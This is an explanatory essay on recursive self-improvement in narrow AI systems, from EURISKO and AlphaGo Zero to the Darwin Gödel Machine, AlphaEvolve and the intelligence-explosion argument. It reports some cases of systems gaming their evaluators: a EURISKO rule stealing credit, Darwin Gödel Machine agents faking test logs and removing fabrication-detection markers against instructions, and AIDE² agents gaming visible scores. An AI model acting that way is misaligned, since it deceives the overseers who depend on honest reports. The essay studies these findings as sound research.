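# Can a narrow AI system improve itself without people noticing? The arguments and the evidence

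## The question and its parts

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to make a better version of itself, and each gain makes it better at making further gains. In 1965, long before any machine could try this, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine clever enough to design better machines would start an "intelligence explosion" and leave human ability far behind.

A narrow AI system is a program that is good at one kind of work and little else. In one version of the idea, a narrow system whose only skill is improving software might improve its own software, use the improved version to find further improvements, and continue until its makers no longer understand it.

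The idea of a narrow AI system improving itself unnoticed was a thought experiment for decades, but parts of it are now routine engineering. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, and 74% of those papers appeared in 2026. The systems vary widely, from one that re-reads a draft and corrects a mistake to one that rewrites its own program code. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a model is made.

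### How developers make a model and change it

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with incoming text to predict what text comes next. Developers set the weights through training. They start with random values, feed in text and measure how badly the model predicts each next word. A standard procedure then moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of words, the model predicts well and has picked up a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning. Training takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's account of the International AI Safety Report 2026.

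A second stage, post-training, makes the raw predictor useful, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers increasingly look for gains there. One of its main tools is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an evaluator scores the attempts, and training makes the patterns behind the high scores more likely. The evaluator can be a proof checker, a suite of software tests, another model or a person, and its scores determine what counts as "better". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes the variant behind much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, in which an automatic check marks each answer right or wrong.

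When training ends, the weights normally stop changing. A model that answers a million questions on Tuesday is the same file on Wednesday, and it has learned nothing from them unless its developers put the transcripts into a later training run. (Some systems do update their weights while in use, a technique known as test-time training.)

Much can change around fixed weights, though. Developers surround a model with a scaffold of prompts, tools, memory and code, which makes it an agent that can act, look at the result and act again. They check whether a change helped by running a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks. SWE-bench, for instance, gives a model a real codebase and a bug report, and accepts the repair if it passes the project's own tests. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that SWE-bench scores rose from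 the low single digits to nearly full marks in two years. A benchmark with scores that high is saturated, which means it can't register further gains.

Anthropic divides the work of building the next model into engineering (writing the code, setting up the machines, overseeing the training run) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results). Most of the compute goes to experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Experiments lead to better methods, which by the paper's figures cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Because such gains need no new chips, they are the obvious place for AI to improve AI.

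### Where an improvement can land

Chen and colleagues define self-improvement as a system helping to produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, with some evaluator defining "better". The definition doesn't specify what the improvement changes. There are at least six possibilities, some of which are far easier for a system to reach than others.

| Place | What changes | How long the change lasts | Can the system reach it? |
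|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The model revises a draft answer or program | Until the task ends | Yes, in any conversation |
| Scaffold | The agent edits its prompts, tools or memory notes | Until someone removes the edit | Yes, if it has permission to write to those files |
| Weights | A training run alters the numbers in the model | For the life of that version | Only through a training program outside the model |
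| Training data | The model writes or filters examples for a later run | As long as later versions train on them | Partly; a person or a program usually selects what goes in |
| Evaluator | The test or judge that defines "better" | Every later gain depends on it | Only if the model writes the tests or acts as the judge |
| Design of a successor | The structure and training method of the next model | Potentially across generations | Through research work, with people still setting the goals |

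The scaffold consists of text and ordinary code, so an agent that can edit files can edit its own instructions, and a person can read the edit afterwards. A model cannot change its weights by answering questions, because that requires running a training program. An agent with access to the right machines could start that program itself, so the barrier is partly a lack of permission rather than ability. A person who compares the weights before and after training finds billions of slightly different numbers rather than an edit they can read.

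It also matters who checks the changes. A person may review each one, or an automatic signal may check them while people audit the results and decide what to release. Nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed is of the second kind. They found few fully closed loops, in which a system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. Most of the papers also describe bounded self-improvement, in which a system works against a fixed outside test and stops improving when the test can't measure any further gains. A system that could also rewrite the test would not have this limit, but nothing would guarantee that it was still getting better at anything.

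### Narrow and general

Narrowness is a matter of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), set out six levels of generality, from G.0 (no ability at any task) to G.5 (the whole range of human cognitive tasks). They place AlphaGo, which only plays the board game Go, at G.1, and Waymo's self-driving car, which handles a set of related tasks, at G.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, reaches G.3 when it has tools, because it works across several domains that require different abilities. A general system in the usual sense begins around G.4, with competence in most human cognitive domains. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the threshold at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

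A large AI model can still be narrow. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute above a threshold as a first indication that a model is general-purpose. But a model that can only transcribe speech or enlarge images is not general-purpose even if it exceeds the threshold, as the law firm Freshfields explains.

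Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, are about as narrow as AI systems can be, however strong they are at their tasks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists both as superhuman single-task systems.

A coding agent is harder to classify. It does one kind of thing, but programs can be about payroll, proteins or chess, and the language model inside the agent can probably draft a contract too. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) objects to calling such models either narrow or general. It argues that calling a model narrow because it "only does language" stretches the idea of a single domain until it means nothing, while calling it general because it does many things with language erases the distinction between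 narrow and general. It proposes measuring narrowness by how much adapting people have to do on the system's behalf, so that a system needing a hundred human interventions per deployment is narrower than one needing ten. This measure is sensible for many purposes but awkward for this question, because a system that took over its own improvement would become less narrow by definition.

Defining narrowness by breadth of tasks avoids the circularity, so a narrow system is best understood as one competent in a single domain or a few related ones. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that whoever makes the claim picks the set. A coding agent tested only on code will look narrow even if it can do other things.

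A narrow system's ability to improve itself depends more on what its domain contains than on how wide the domain is. A Go program can get stronger by training on games against itself, as AlphaGo did, but people designed the training procedure, and getting better at Go does not make the program better at designing one. Code is different because people build AI systems by writing it, so a better coding agent can work on the programs that will train the next one.

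Cunningham and colleagues' economic model separates a "narrow" capability, skill at improving AI algorithms, from a "broad" capability that affects the rest of the economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow one, so in the model a system could rapidly get better at making AI more efficient while staying mediocre at nearly everything else. They call this sharp separation a strong simplification, and expect that a real acceleration of this sort would also include other work that is easy to check, such as much of mathematics.

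### What counts as the self

Early writers had a single program in mind. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, the lead author of that economic paper, collects six decades of definitions. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 account of a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and modify itself. Later definitions are mostly not limited to a single program. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky wrote that AI that could automate scientific progress might be "either a single system or a collection of systems". Anthropic's 2026 essay uses the term only for a system that designs and develops its own successor without help.

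"Self-improvement" is an odd term for one model training another from scratch, because the second model need not keep any of the first one's weights. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, calls this the "easy" version. In the "hard" version, a model redesigns its own structure and keeps its memories and goals, which the post suggests may be impossible with neural networks. One commenter replied that the cases form a continuum, and gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writing most of the code used to improve itself.

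Most writers now count the wider loop of models, people and machines as self-improvement, for two reasons that seem sound. The first is that this is how AI improves. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of newly merged code by May 2026. The second is that forecasters need to know whether better models speed up further improvement, and it makes little difference to them whether the improved model is the same individual as its predecessor. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, observes in a staff note that everyone who uses the term means that models' abilities feed back to some degree into improving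 models. They disagree about how much feedback is enough. Some accept any amount, while others insist on faster-than-exponential growth or on a process with no people in it.

Cunningham and colleagues object that if any contribution counts, the term could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity, such as hammers, which people use to make better hammers. They set the term aside and ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the supply of human researchers, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing.

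Salvaggio adds that every improvement loop needs something to supply a signal that stands in for human judgement, so how much credit the machine gets depends on where one draws the boundary of the "self". The boundary also affects how easily the improvement could go unnoticed. If the loop runs through several hundred engineers, each of them has a chance to see something odd, but if a program edits itself overnight, nobody has that chance until the morning.

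### Five questions in one

Asking whether a narrow system could improve itself without people noticing runs together five questions that have different answers and call for different evidence.

1. Can a narrow system improve itself at all?
2. Does the gain feed the next gain? A Go program that trains against itself gets better at Go, which is a different thing from getting better at improving.
3. Does the process last? A loop can feed itself for a while and then meet a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give the case of a kernel, a small routine that a chip runs over and over: if it already works at half its possible efficiency, no amount of cleverness can do more than double it.
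4. Does the improvement spread beyond the domain where it began?
5. Would people notice?

The old fear is justified only if the answer to each of the first four questions is yes and the answer to the last is no. There is plenty of evidence for a yes to the first question, but it is easy to mistake it for evidence about the others.

### Three ways of noticing

"Noticing" is also ambiguous. It could mean seeing that a system's ability has risen, which requires repeating a test on which its score can still go up. It could mean seeing that AI caused the rise, which requires comparing the result with what would have happened without the AI's contribution. Or it could mean seeing what changed inside the system, which requires reading its scaffold and finding some way to interpret its weights.

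Suppose a company has an agent that speeds up numerical software. Each month the company runs it on the same 200 routines. In March the agent makes them three times faster on average, and in June four and a half times. The company has noticed that the agent got better.

Between March and June, however, engineers rewrote the agent's instructions, and the company adopted a newer compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions. The agent also added 900 notes to a memory file that it reads at the start of every task, and the company trained the underlying model further on the agent's best solutions. Nobody tested these changes separately, so the notes and solutions, which the agent produced itself, may account for most of the rise or none of it.

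The company could find out with fairly little work how much the agent had contributed to its own improvement. It could keep the new instructions and the new compiler, empty the memory file, restore the March weights and run the 200 routines again. This test would not show what the extra training did. The model may have learned a better general method for laying out data in memory, or it may have learned to recognise the company's timing program and write fast code only when that program is running. The monthly score could be four and a half in either case.

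Real developers face a version of the same problem. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It also estimated, "with substantial uncertainty", that AI assistance accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful in reaching that estimate, saying it might help competitors.

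## What narrow systems have achieved by improving themselves

### EURISKO

In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began work at Stanford University on EURISKO, the first well-known program to rewrite its own methods. His previous program, AM, had rediscovered prime numbers and other elementary mathematics by following about 250 rules of thumb, but had then stopped producing interesting results. Lenat thought this happened because AM's concepts had changed while its rules stayed the same.

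EURISKO stored its rules in the same form as the rest of its knowledge. Each rule was a record with labelled slots for when it applied, what it did and how much it was "worth", on a scale up to 1,000. The program picked a task from a ranked list, applied the relevant rules and gave credit to those that produced useful results. Rules with a high worth ran more often. Because rules were records too, some could work on other rules, for instance by narrowing one that ran too often.

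In 1981 Lenat used EURISKO to design his entry for a national tournament of the wargame Traveller, in which players design a fleet of spaceships within a fixed budget. The program simulated thousands of battles, adjusted its designs and settled on a swarm of slow, heavily armoured ships, which won. EURISKO won again the next year under changed rules. Lenat helped a good deal. After every twelve hours or so of machine time, he went through the program's results and threw out any of its rules that looked bad. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and EURISKO about 40%.

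One rule that the program had written reached almost the maximum worth, and at first Lenat couldn't see why. Whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. The program could change its own scoring system, and Lenat eventually had to protect some of the code from it.

Good new rules also became scarce. Lenat and John Seely Brown, of the research centre Xerox PARC, later explained that AM's concepts had been very short programs, so a small random change often produced another meaningful concept. Rules of thumb were longer, and similar changes usually broke them. In 1984 Lenat moved on to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

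### Self-play and automated design

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, had an evaluator it could not exploit, because the rules of Go determine who has won. It learned the game without any human examples. A neural network took a position as input and produced a probability for each possible move, p, and an estimate of who would win, v. Before choosing a move, the program also ran a search of 1,600 simulations, which followed promising moves, evaluated the positions they led to and concentrated on the sequences that still looked strong. The search produced revised move probabilities, π, which were better than p because they took later moves into account.

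At the end of the game the program knew the result, z, which was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the network's weights, θ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² pulls the network's estimate towards the actual result, and −π · log p pulls the network's choice of move before any search towards the choice that the search made. The last term only keeps the weights from growing too large. In the next games, the search starts from the improved network and finds better moves, which the network then learns to match.

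After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days and reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from differences in rating. Without the search, the same network rated only 3,055. The program can learn from its own games because the moves it chooses with search are far better than those the network chooses alone, so the network can be trained on them. DeepMind's AlphaZero then applied nearly the same procedure to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips.

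Training improved only the network. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that the learning algorithm stayed fixed. The program's rating also rose more slowly as training went on.

Automated architecture search applied the same kind of trial and error to the design of neural networks. In 2017 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network, the controller, to write descriptions of image-recognition networks. A program built and trained each design, then measured its accuracy on images not used in its training. The controller's reward was based on that accuracy. The search tested 12,800 designs on 800 graphics processors. Its best network had an error rate of 3.65% on the test images in a standard benchmark, 0.09 percentage points lower than a comparable human design.

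The controller learned to propose better networks but never redesigned itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses architecture search as its example of "weak" recursive self-improvement, in which a system optimises its performance within a fixed algorithm and the returns inevitably diminish. In the "strong" kind, the system's capacity to improve also grows.

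### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. It alternates between working on whatever task its owner has set and searching for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its complete program, its environment and a utility function, which defines success. The search is for one kind of theorem, about a possible replacement p′ for the current program p:

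expected utility of switching to p′ now > expected utility of keeping p and searching on

The machine switches to p′ as soon as it proves that switching now is better than continuing to search. This condition is demanding because further searching might turn up something better than p′. A rewrite that passes is therefore the best available choice according to the machine's own axioms. The same theorem covers changes to the proof search, so the machine doesn't need a second machine to check it.

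Nobody can run a self-improving system at a useful scale if it must first prove that each change is beneficial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that receives a new testing tool. Although the tool seems clearly useful, its effect depends on the model's training and the task, so it can help in one setup and confuse the agent in another. Proving that the tool helps would require axioms that capture how billions of weights respond to it, and nobody has those axioms.

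Searching for long proofs would be hopeless in any case, because if each step allows ten possibilities, there are 10ⁿ candidate proofs of n steps. *Self-Referential Introspection* also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary rewrite is an improvement, so a machine that accepts only proven improvements will miss some good ones. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that a feasible version was out of reach until capable language-model agents arrived. Those agents no longer had to prove that a change was an improvement.

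### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The system that Zhang and colleagues built in 2025 tests its rewrites instead of proving them. It is a coding agent, a scaffold written in the programming language Python around a model whose weights never change. The first agent had two simple tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. From there the system repeated a cycle:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. High scorers have a better chance, and agents that already have many working offspring have a worse one, but no agent's chance is zero.
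2. The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, and then more if it does well.
5. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The archive lets the search recover from bad steps. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, but later changes more than made up for the losses. A version of the system that kept only the latest agent did worse, because one poor edit made every later improvement harder.

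After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the share rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. So perhaps a third of the apparent gain on Polyglot came from picking an agent that happened to suit those 50 tasks.

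The agents' inventions were sensible and fairly ordinary. They learned to view a file by line numbers and replace a specific string, whereas the first agent had handled whole files. They also made several attempts at a task, asked a model to choose the best, and kept a record of earlier attempts. Some of the improvement may come from the extra compute used by making several attempts. The changes also helped when the agents ran on a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the original scaffold solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

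The developers also caught the system cheating. Sakana AI, the company behind part of the work, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that an agent wrote a fake log showing that a set of software tests had passed, when it had never run them. The log then became part of the text the agent worked from, and the agent went on to treat its untested changes as sound.

The researchers scored the system on this kind of fabrication and asked it to improve its score. It often found real fixes. In other cases it disobeyed explicit instructions and removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect fabrication, and one agent that did this got a perfect score. Sakana AI caught this easily because the archive records every edit. EURISKO's name-stealing rule had exploited a similar weakness four decades earlier.

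### The successors

By late 2026 there were several of these machines, each changing a different part of the cycle. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from late 2025, changed how the system picks parents. An agent's own score doesn't reliably predict how good its descendants will be, so this system pools their results with the agent's own. If an agent and its descendants have solved S tasks and failed F, the agent's rating is S/(S + F). An agent with mediocre results but excellent descendants can then receive more of the search effort.

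*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed the evidence behind each edit. Earlier systems usually showed the agent a single failed attempt. This one can also show it another agent's attempt at the same task, or several of its own attempts at different tasks, which helps to distinguish a persistent weakness from a one-off failure. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, changes to the scaffold alone raised the score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%. With a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the finished scaffold scored 96.9%, which leaves little room for further improvement on the benchmark.

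Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the agents use very different models. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 50.0% for the Darwin machine and 56.7% for the Huxley machine on small sets of SWE-bench tasks, but the two used different models. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compares them more directly, on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of the benchmark. Both machines started at 60.0%. The Darwin machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley machine 88.3%, so the Huxley machine's cleverer choice of parents gained it about one extra task.

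*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites an agent whose job is to optimise code for AI research. Every version of the agent gets the same budget in dollars for each task, so that none can score better by spending more. The agent sees one set of scores while it works, and the system uses a hidden set to decide whether to keep a rewrite. In an eight-day run, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the hidden score from 0.703 to 0.778. A commercial agent that staff at the company behind AIDE² had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs kept only two and four rewrites.

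The rate of cheating also fell, although nobody had asked for that. On separate tasks, the agent gamed its visible score in 32% of cases, down from 55%, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. Srikanth and colleagues had designed the hidden grades so that gaming would bring no benefit, which may be why this loop reduced cheating while the Darwin machine produced fake logs.

### Reaching the model itself

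None of these systems changed the model's weights. *RSI-Env* (2026) describes an environment in which an agent can change both its scaffold and its weights. One agent raised its score on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, from 82% to 85% by editing its scaffold. The updated agent then wrote 48 training examples and trained the model on them, raising the score to 88%. In other tests, performance sometimes improved on the target benchmark but got worse elsewhere.

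AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is the best-known case of an AI system speeding up the training of its own underlying model. A person gives it a program, marks the parts it may change and supplies a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve then prompts Google's Gemini models to edit high-scoring earlier versions, runs the edited programs and stores the good ones for later rounds. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best known method had needed 49. It also improved the scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

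Google DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve to improve a matrix multiplication kernel for training Gemini. The new version was 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

A kernel that runs 23% faster takes 1/1.23, or about 81%, of its former time, a saving of 19%. That saving shortened the whole training run by 1%, so the kernel originally took up about 5% of the run, and even cutting its running time to zero would have made training only about 5% shorter. Further savings had to come from other parts of the process, each with its own limit. Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and estimated that the improvement would take months to feed back into a new AlphaEvolve.

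Engineers have since applied the method to the layout of code across whole data centres and to programs that compute on encrypted data, according to Chen and colleagues, who consider AlphaEvolve the clearest existing example of AI output feeding back into AI development.

### Why the gains level off

Each of these systems kept a change because an evaluator scored it well, so it could improve only in ways the evaluator detected. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability and find that systems with more reliable evaluators tended to demonstrate stronger self-improvement, though they describe this as a qualitative pattern and haven't measured it.

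Proof checkers give the most reliable feedback, because a sound one never accepts a false proof, however many attempts a system makes. Software tests and benchmarks come next. They catch many errors, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Learned judges, which are models trained or instructed to grade other models' work, are less reliable still. If a system optimises heavily for such a judge's score, the true quality of its work rises for a while and then falls, even as the score keeps rising. A model's assessment of its own work is the easiest feedback to get, but it is the least reliable.

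That last signal can be weak. In an influential 2023 study, Huang and colleagues found that language models mostly could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made their answers worse. To see how this can happen, suppose a model has 80 of 100 answers right and, unable to tell which, changes ten at random. It will spoil about eight right answers and, at best, repair about two wrong ones.

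In a later experiment, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work over ten rounds. Chen and colleagues report that the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55% over the rounds, so the models were increasingly rewording what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round led them to add more new information again. Self-criticism helps more when a model is checking an explicit constraint, such as a word limit, than when it is reviewing an open-ended argument.

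The experiment by Ren and colleagues seems at first to contradict this. Their system, ELITE, evolves without using task scores. It writes several separate modifications of the same agent, reads the resulting code and combines the compatible ideas into a new agent. It reached 85.6% on the 60 tasks where the Darwin machine reached 86.7%, in about a ninth of the time.

But fixed programs provided a different outside check by testing whether each new agent could run, use its tools and keep its required interfaces. When the researchers removed the filter on invalid versions, performance collapsed. The model also started with considerable knowledge of what well-built software looks like. ELITE suggests that a self-improvement loop can work with much less testing than the Darwin machine used, at least for improvements that a competent programmer would recognise on reading the code.

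Another option is to improve the evaluator along with the agent. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent and an AI code reviewer evolve together. For a stretch of the search, one frozen reviewer grades every agent. Meanwhile, rival reviewers compete on a fixed set of code changes already known to be acceptable or not. If a rival does better than the current reviewer on that set, the rival takes over and the system erases the old reviewer's grades.

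On the software benchmark DeepSWE, a search with a fixed evaluator stopped finding better agents and ended with one that solved 75.0% of unseen tasks. The search with evolving reviewers kept improving its agents and reached 82.1%. This is good evidence that the fixed evaluator was limiting the search. The loop still depends on outside judgement, because reviewers are compared on a fixed set of labelled examples. Without those examples, the easiest way for a reviewer and a coder to do well together would be for the reviewer to become lenient.

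A reliable evaluator isn't sufficient either. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which a model trained on programming problems with an accurate pass-or-fail signal. Its success rate rose, then fell within the same run, sometimes nearly to zero. The scaffold-editing systems are limited because the model inside them never changes. Better tools help the model use the abilities it has, but at some point it is already using most of them.

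### Model collapse and Zenil's argument

Loops that change the weights also risk model collapse, in which a model trained on an earlier model's text tends to lose the rarer parts of the original material. Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words of human text, and each new model learns from 1,000 words written by its predecessor. The chance that the word never appears in the sample is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model that has never seen the word won't write it, so every later model will lack it too.

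In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that training models on machine-generated data can cause them to collapse. *Self-Referential Introspection* cites later work in which even a tiny fraction of such data caused collapse, after which larger training sets no longer helped.

The computer scientist Hector Zenil has turned this concern into a general argument. Zenil argues that if the share of the training signal that comes from outside the system shrinks towards zero over successive rounds, the system must degenerate, losing variety and making larger errors. Chance errors carry over from each round to the next, and eventually no outside signal is left to correct them. A self-training system can avoid this, he says, only if it keeps receiving outside signal or gains some way to build explicit symbolic models of the world.

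The argument is a serious problem for a model that learns only from its own unchecked writing, but much less of one where outside feedback is easy to get. AlphaGo Zero trained entirely on its own games and didn't collapse, because the rules of Go determined who won each one. That check doesn't become less accurate as more games are played, and neither does a proof checker as it checks more proofs.

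Few practical systems are cut off from outside input, because developers mix in human data, filter what the model writes and run the programs it writes. Chen and colleagues conclude that pure closed loops do degrade, but that nobody has established how little outside signal is enough to prevent it. They also cite a more hopeful argument from Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, that even a closed system could master any skill if its feedback were informative and well aimed, its experience broad enough and its capacity sufficient. The difficulty then lies in the feedback, which nobody knows how to automate for tasks such as choosing a good research question.

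### How recursive these systems were

Most of the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed is bounded, but a bounded system can also be recursive if each gain helps to produce the next. The Darwin machine, for example, never changes its benchmark, but the agent that makes each edit is a product of earlier edits.

A higher score doesn't show that a system has become better at improving. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent that revises its own search procedure as it works. On a problem that involved packing circles into a space, its score had risen by less than 0.0001 over 17 attempts, and it improved again after the agent began passing its best arrangement to its helpers. In seven other runs, the original procedure produced nothing better than the starting program, and all the progress came after the agent had changed that procedure. These results suggest that the agent may have become better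 at improving, but *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cautions that stronger search results alone don't establish that the search mechanism has evolved.

A better test is to start the old improver and the new one from the same point and compare how far each gets. The Darwin machine's developers came close to this by running a version in which the original agent made all the edits. That version's gains tapered off quickly, while the full system kept improving. So better coding agents were apparently also better at editing coding agents, which is plausible when both jobs consist of writing code.

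The test in *Hyperagents* is more direct. In the original Darwin machine, a fixed, hand-written procedure turned the agent's failures into instructions for the next edit. Zhang and colleagues let the system edit that procedure too. They had it develop on two kinds of task: predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and designing rewards for robot training. They then froze the evolved improver and gave it 50 attempts to build an agent for a new task, which was to grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They scored the improver by subtracting the starting agent's score from the best new agent's score.

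The original improver's median gain was 0.0, and the evolved improver's was 0.63. The gain was still 0.62 when the evolved improver was moved to the new task without the agent it had been improving. It had developed methods that a human engineer would also find useful, such as keeping a log of which changes had worked and a record of why others had failed.

This is the clearest evidence in the literature that a system has improved its own way of improving. The gain is less impressive than it looks, because the starting agent scored zero for failing to give its answers in the required format. In a longer comparison, where both improvers could also keep changing themselves for 200 rounds, the evolved improver's head start mostly disappeared. It reached 0.64 and the original reached 0.61, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

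AIDE² is less recursive than its description suggests. In the main run, the human-built agent proposed all the rewrites, including those to the improved versions. Srikanth and colleagues also had one of the improved agents propose rewrites. It found further improvements, but the results were too noisy to tell whether it did better than the human-built agent, and more runs would have been too expensive.

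The cases differ in how much of the improving the improved system does itself.

| System | What improved | What made the next improvement | How recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Its rules of thumb | The changed rules, with Lenat weeding them | Recursive in design, but useful new rules ran short |
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | A game-playing network | A fixed training procedure, fed by the better network's games | Recursive within one game |
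| Architecture search | Designs for other networks | A controller that learned but kept its own design | Barely |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's scaffold | The improved agent, under fixed instructions | Partly, with support from a control run |
| Hyperagents | The scaffold and the improvement procedure | The improved procedure | The most clearly recursive, but with no lasting lead |
| AIDE² | A research agent's code | A human-built agent in the main run | Not in the main run, and unclear in the follow-up |
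| AlphaEvolve | Code for training Gemini | Later Gemini models, after some months | Recursive, with a 1% saving in training time |

None of these loops has been shown to improve faster from one round to the next, and feedback alone would not be enough to make that happen. In AIDE²'s longest run, the seven successful rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the last 14 attempts produced nothing better.

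## The intelligence-explosion argument, premise by premise

The self-improvement loops engineers have built so far do not speed up from one round to the next. The argument that one eventually will speed up is older than all of them, and its first version used hardly any evidence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would do the same in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

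Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and declined to guess how later ones would work, since machines would be designing them. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the end of the twentieth century. He also called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often leave out that condition, but *Technological Singularity*, a 1993 essay by the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, quotes it.

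Part of the argument is close to pure logic. Suppose M is the best machine people can design, and M can design better machines than people can. Then M can design a machine better than itself. But it doesn't follow that the next improvement will be as large, or that a machine that is cleverer overall will also be a better designer. An endless series of improvements can add up to very little if each is much smaller than the one before.

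Good's machine is also nearly the opposite of a narrow system, since it outperforms every person at every intellectual task. If self-improvement required such a machine, a narrow system could not begin it.

### Starting from a weaker machine

Yudkowsky's seed AI removes that requirement. LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes a program that starts with minimal intelligence and rewrites its own source code, over and over and without human help, until it reasons as well as a person or better. The skill it needs first is skill at designing AI. It can be hopeless at law or poetry in the meantime, provided that each rewrite makes it better at rewriting. (The entry still classes the seed as an artificial general intelligence, presumably because of what it would grow into.)

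The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
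3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise is qualified by the phrase "absent defeaters", where defeaters include disasters, active prevention and unwillingness. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so Chalmers is claiming much less than the overnight takeover described in popular accounts.

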